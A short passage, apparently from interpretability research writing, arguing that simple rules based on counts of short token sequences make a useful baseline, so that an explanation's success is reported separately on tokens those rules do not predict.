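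The rules would be more useful as a baseline for other methods. If an explanation succeeds on 70% of tokens and the rules already match two-thirds of them, most of its successes could be on tokens predictable from counts of short sequences. Researchers could report the explanation's success rate separately for tokens that no rule matches, where a correct prediction is much better evidence that they understand something about the model.
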